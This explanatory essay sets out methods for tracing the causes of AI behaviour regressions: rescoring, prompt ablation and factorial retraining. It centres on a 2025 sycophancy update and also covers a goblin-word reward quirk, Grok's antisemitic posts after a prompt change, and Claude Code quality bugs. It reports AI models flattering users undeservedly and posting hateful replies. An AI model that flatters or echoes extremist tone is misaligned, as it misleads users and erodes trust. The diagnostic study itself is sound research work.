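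OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less often. But GPT-5.5, which never offered the personality, mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 had without the personality. The habit was evidently in the new model's weights, so retiring the prompt could not remove it. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. As a stopgap, the company added an instruction to Codex to avoid talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

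The published investigation doesn't include an experiment that changes the training. OpenAI removed the reward responsible for the goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data in the same cleanup, so if a later model stopped mentioning goblins, we couldn't tell which fix had worked. Bogdanovici's blog post *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* lists other missing information, including absolute rates, confidence intervals and the separate contributions of the prompt, the reward and the fine-tuning data.

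Even so, this is much better evidence than OpenAI has published about any component of the April 2025 update. The audit found that a reward favored the words, that they became more common during training, and that they appeared again in the data for the next model. Each step used records that a company can keep from any training run. OpenAI has not published a similar audit of HH.

### Why flattery is harder to trace than a word

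A program can count the word "goblin" in millions of answers, and few people would dispute the total. Interpreting such counts can still take judgment, since OpenAI found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Sycophantic answers are harder to count because someone has to decide whether each user deserved the praise, and experts disagree about where to draw the line.

Sycophancy may also have several sources. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 saved versions of open models from different stages of training. Every pretrained model already tended to defer to a claim in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. The tendency to abandon an answer when the user objects was largely absent at that stage but present in every version after post-training. An investigator who combined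 the two behaviors and looked for a single origin would get an unclear answer.

A simple rate can mislead even for one behavior. Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and read the probability that a model gave to each option. Let its lead be

lead = log *P*(own answer) − log *P*(suggested answer)

before anyone makes a suggestion, and let the push be the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A push of 2 can change the answer of a model with a lead of 1, but not that of a model with a lead of 3. So if HH gave way to users more often than GG, it may have been more easily influenced, or it may just have been less sure of its answers. Yao and colleagues therefore compare models on questions where the lead is similar. Their method doesn't carry over easily to praise for a business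 plan, which has no answer key.

The goblin investigators could also compare users who had chosen Nerdy with those who hadn't. In April 2025 everyone received the same update within two days, so the closest comparison groups were people who had turned memory off and people in the A/B test, who had used HH while everyone else was still using GG.

### Tracing faults in the text around a model

Investigators can find a cause more easily when an update changes only the text or software around the model and not its weights, because they can undo a change in minutes. Two companies have described investigations of this kind.

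On July 8, 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that an update the night before had accidentally added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. The company ran "multiple ablations and experiments", removing parts of the prompt and testing the bot again. It published the result three days after the incident.

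The full statement, reposted on the website *groks instructies*, lists 11 added instructions. xAI identified three of them as responsible. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. After deleting all the added instructions, xAI simulated the threads that had set off the offensive replies and tested the bot on them.

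Removing 11 lines one at a time takes only 12 versions of the prompt, including the complete one. Testing all 2,048 combinations would also be feasible, because none requires training. xAI did not say which combinations it tried or whether one of the three lines was enough on its own, and it published no rates. Still, the instruction to reflect the tone of a post closely resembles the line about matching the user's vibe in ChatGPT's old system prompt. If that instruction could make Grok echo extremists, the idea that the ChatGPT line amplified HH's flattery is worth testing properly.

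Anthropic's case was harder because several faults overlapped. In March and April 2026, users of its coding tool, Claude Code, complained that the model had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces these complaints to three separate changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. A bug had made the model repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for more than an hour. And a new line in the system prompt had strictly limited the length of the model's messages.

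| Dates in 2026 | Less reasoning by default | Lost-reasoning bug | Length limits in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4–25 | Yes | No | No |
| March 26–April 6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| April 7–9 | No | Yes | No |
| April 10–15 | No | No | No |
| April 16–20 | No | No | Yes |

In principle, this schedule is far more informative than a single bundled release because it supplies five different combinations, but a staggered release helps only if someone measures the right thing throughout. The changes affected different groups of users, and Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation. Its own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first.

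Anthropic's length limits had passed several weeks of internal testing. The company found the harm by removing lines from the prompt and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both models it checked. The same could have happened with OpenAI's April components. Anthropic also said that the length limits caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, which suggests an interaction, but it published no figures for the separate lines.

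The bug took more than a week to find, partly because two unrelated experiments interfered. One of them, a change to how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions run from the command line. A component can therefore hide a fault as well as cause one. Someone testing the April 2025 bundle would need to use the exact prompt, memory settings and software that ordinary users had.

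### Rescoring saved answers

The easiest informative test for the April 2025 update is the one OpenAI later used on the goblins. If OpenAI kept the model's answers from reinforcement learning, it could grade each one for sycophancy without looking at its reward, then measure the difference between the scores each reward signal gave to sycophantic and candid answers to the same prompt.

These differences are the slopes, *b*ᵢ, in the earlier formula for the total reward, *B* = Σ *w*ᵢ*b*ᵢ. OpenAI knows the weights, so it could calculate the total with and without each change. This would test directly, though approximately, whether the user-feedback reward was enough by itself to make the total positive. It would also show whether the primary reward signal penalized flattery, as OpenAI said it did.

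The audit should include answers from several points in the training run, since a reward may favor flattery more strongly once the model has learned new ways to flatter. It should cover creative work as well as factual questions.

Average scores can still mislead when training is strong, but a slightly more expensive test reduces this problem. The investigator has GG write *N* answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest total reward, first with the user-feedback reward included and then without it. Shapira and colleagues proved that this kind of selection changes the average level of agreement, *A*, by exactly

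Δ*A* = *N* × Cov(*A*, *U*^(*N*−1))

where *U* is an answer's reward rank, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A larger *N* gives more influence to the very best-scoring answers, much as stronger training does. Suppose that GG flatters 10% of the time. If its flattering answers rank no higher than the others, choosing the best of eight leaves the rate at 10%. If they always rank at the top, the rate rises to 57%, because 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57. The difference between the two selections, with and without the new reward, would estimate what that reward added, without any training.

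Rescoring can't test components that aren't reward signals, such as fresher data used as example answers. Yang and colleagues developed a test that could help with these components. They gave their three open models 450 questions in which a user states an opinion, and recorded how each model's internal activity differed between answers that agreed with the user and answers that did not. They then measured how strongly the training data activated this pattern. In all three models, the four datasets that activated it most were collections of example answers, not preference data. Training also used 7 to 43 times as many example answers as preference examples.

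OpenAI could compare its old and new data in the same way, but it would need to check the results. Artificially adding the pattern raised one model's average sycophancy score from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100, but another's only from 27.2 to 28.0. Yang and colleagues treat a high score for a dataset as suggestive, not as proof that the dataset causes sycophancy.

A reward can also pass on a trait that nobody would notice in the scored answers. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used AI judges that preferred certain animals, such as sloths or lemurs, to score unrelated material such as numbers. It found that the trained model could pick up the judge's preference from a few percent of the variation in the reward. When the researchers removed the part of the reward that differed between judges, the preference no longer transferred in the two cases tested. So if rescoring found no reward for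 sycophancy, the user-feedback reward would be a less likely cause, but it would not be ruled out.

### Testing the models that OpenAI already had

The next step is to run the saved models, GG and HH, on the same messages in all eight combinations of model, system prompt (old or new), and memory (on or off). If HH remains far more sycophantic than GG when both have the old prompt and no memory, most of the increase came from the weights. If the difference nearly disappears, the system prompt or memory mattered more. The same test would show whether memory increased HH's flattery more than GG's, as OpenAI's remarks about memory seem to suggest.

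None of this involves retraining, so differences between training runs do not add noise. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 30% and 40%, an investigator would need about 470 separate conversations for each combination. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily collect that many, although grading the answers reliably would require care. The test conversations should include personal ones like those that caused the trouble, and some should run for many turns.

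Saved versions from partway through HH's training would help show when sycophancy increased. If it jumped during supervised fine-tuning, before any reward signal had acted, the example answers would be the most likely cause, whereas a steady rise during reinforcement learning would point to the rewards. Comparing saved versions cannot separate two reward signals that acted during the same steps, but rescoring could. Versions of the model from January 2025 and earlier would show whether GG was already part of a trend.

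The many unreleased candidates that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe may be the most useful evidence. If some of them lacked the user-feedback reward or used the older data, OpenAI had already trained the models for several of the leave-one-out and add-one tests and would only need to measure how sycophantic they were. The recipes probably differed in several ways at once, since the engineers were trying to build a better product rather than run a controlled experiment, but comparing the candidates would still provide far more information than comparing GG and HH alone.

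Testing the candidates would also settle how much the choice of HH mattered. A correlation between sycophancy and popularity would be harder to establish because only the handful of finalists reached the A/B test. With five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

OpenAI has not said whether it kept the candidates, the intermediate versions or the answers from April's training run. Outside researchers can't run these tests, because they have no access to HH.

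### Retraining with components removed

Retraining is the most expensive test, but it is the only one that directly measures what a component does to the finished model. Suppose the April bundle had four components: the user-feedback reward, the memory change, the fresher data and the personality adjustments. Testing every combination would take 16 training runs, and testing a well-chosen half of the combinations would take eight. Testing the full bundle and then leaving out each component in turn would take five.

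| Design | Training runs | Standard deviation of a measured effect | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full factorial | 16 | 2.2 points | The noise between runs, unless some versions are repeated |
| Half fraction | 8 | 3.1 points | Whether any component is enough alone, or which of two pairs interacted |
| Leave-one-out | 5 | 6.2 points | Whether any component is enough alone, or causes that can replace one another |

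The third column uses the standard deviation of 4.4 points between training runs that Kirouane and Petrocheilos found for accuracy. The factorial designs are more precise because every run contributes to every estimate. In the full factorial, which takes 16 runs, the effect of the user-feedback reward is the difference between the average of the eight models that have it and the average of the eight that don't. In the leave-one-out design, it is the difference between two models. Repeating that design five times would take 25 runs and still leave a standard deviation of 2.8 points, which is larger than the full factorial's with 16 runs. The designs also measure slightly different effects. Leave-one-out gives the effect of removing a component from the April bundle, while a factorial design averages the component's effect over all the combinations tested.

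The standard half fraction could not show whether the user-feedback reward causes flattery by itself or only when at least one other change is present, which is the most disputed question about April. The US standards agency NIST describes this design in its online handbook. Its eight models are the one with no components, the six with exactly two and the one with all four. GG and HH could stand in for the first and last, which would leave only six to train. But the design includes no model with exactly one component or exactly three, so every model with the reward also has at least one other change. All eight models would therefore behave identically in the two cases.

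The eight runs also do not measure every interaction separately. For example, the measured interaction between the reward and the data includes any interaction between memory and personality. An investigator could only guess which pair was responsible from the components' separate effects.

NIST's handbook describes a compromise with 12 runs. The investigator repeats the four runs that lacked the user-feedback reward, this time including it. One of the new models has only the reward, and the other three each combine it with a different pair of the remaining changes. This separates the reward's two-way interactions from those among the other changes, and it includes the crucial test of the reward alone. Alternatively, the investigator can repeat the four runs that had the reward, this time leaving it out, which includes a test of the full bundle minus the reward. Neither option estimates the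 separate effects more precisely than eight runs do, because the additional runs are used to separate the interactions.

These tests are harder in practice than in theory. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training with several reward terms, describes two sets of experiments. All four experiments that changed the structure of the reward finished, but some of those that removed one signal at a time did not, so the paper presents its explanation of what each signal does as a partly tested hypothesis. In one of the completed experiments, removing all the auxiliary reward terms made training collapse, and the model flooded its tools with requests. If training collapsed in a similar way when OpenAI removed a signal from the April update, the resulting model would be of little use for finding what caused the flattery.

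Even 16 runs would test each reward at only one weight, and the results might differ at other weights. The components that OpenAI grouped under "among others" would also remain bundled unless the company tested them separately.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the result each explanation predicts if it accounts for most of the problem. "Like GG" and "like HH" refer to the rate of sycophantic answers.

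| Explanation | Rescoring saved answers | HH with GG's prompt and memory | The other finalists | GG's recipe plus only the reward | April bundle without the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-feedback reward alone | Adding the reward is enough to favor flattery | Like HH | Like HH if they had the reward | Like HH | Like GG |
| Several changes together | Only the combination favors flattery | Like HH | Like HH only if they had the combination | Closer to GG | Closer to GG |
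| Memory or system prompt | No signal has to favor flattery | Like GG | Like HH with HH's prompt and memory | Like GG | Like HH with HH's prompt and memory |
| Choice among versions | No clear prediction | Like HH | Much less sycophantic than HH | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Earlier trend | Signals used for GG already favor flattery | Like HH, but not far above GG | Not far above GG | Not far above GG | Not far above GG |

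Adding only the user-feedback reward to GG's recipe would separate the two leading explanations. Removing the reward from the bundle is the most obvious experiment, but it would not decide between them because both predict that sycophancy would fall. If OpenAI could train only one new version, it should be GG's recipe plus the reward, trained several times.

If HH was a chance result, retraining with its exact recipe should usually produce a less flattering model. This control matters for every other retraining test. Without it, an investigator might remove a component, get a more balanced model and credit the removal, when retraining with the full recipe would have produced the same improvement.

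Real results would probably be less tidy than the table. Suppose that GG gives sycophantic answers 10% of the time, HH 40%, and GG's recipe with only the reward added 25%. The reward by itself would explain half of the increase. The other 15 points could come from the remaining components, from their interactions with the reward, or from both. If the bundle without the reward also gave sycophantic answers 25% of the time, the two effects would add up to the full 30 points. If it gave them 10% of the time, the other components would have no effect without the reward, and the other 15 points would come from an interaction.
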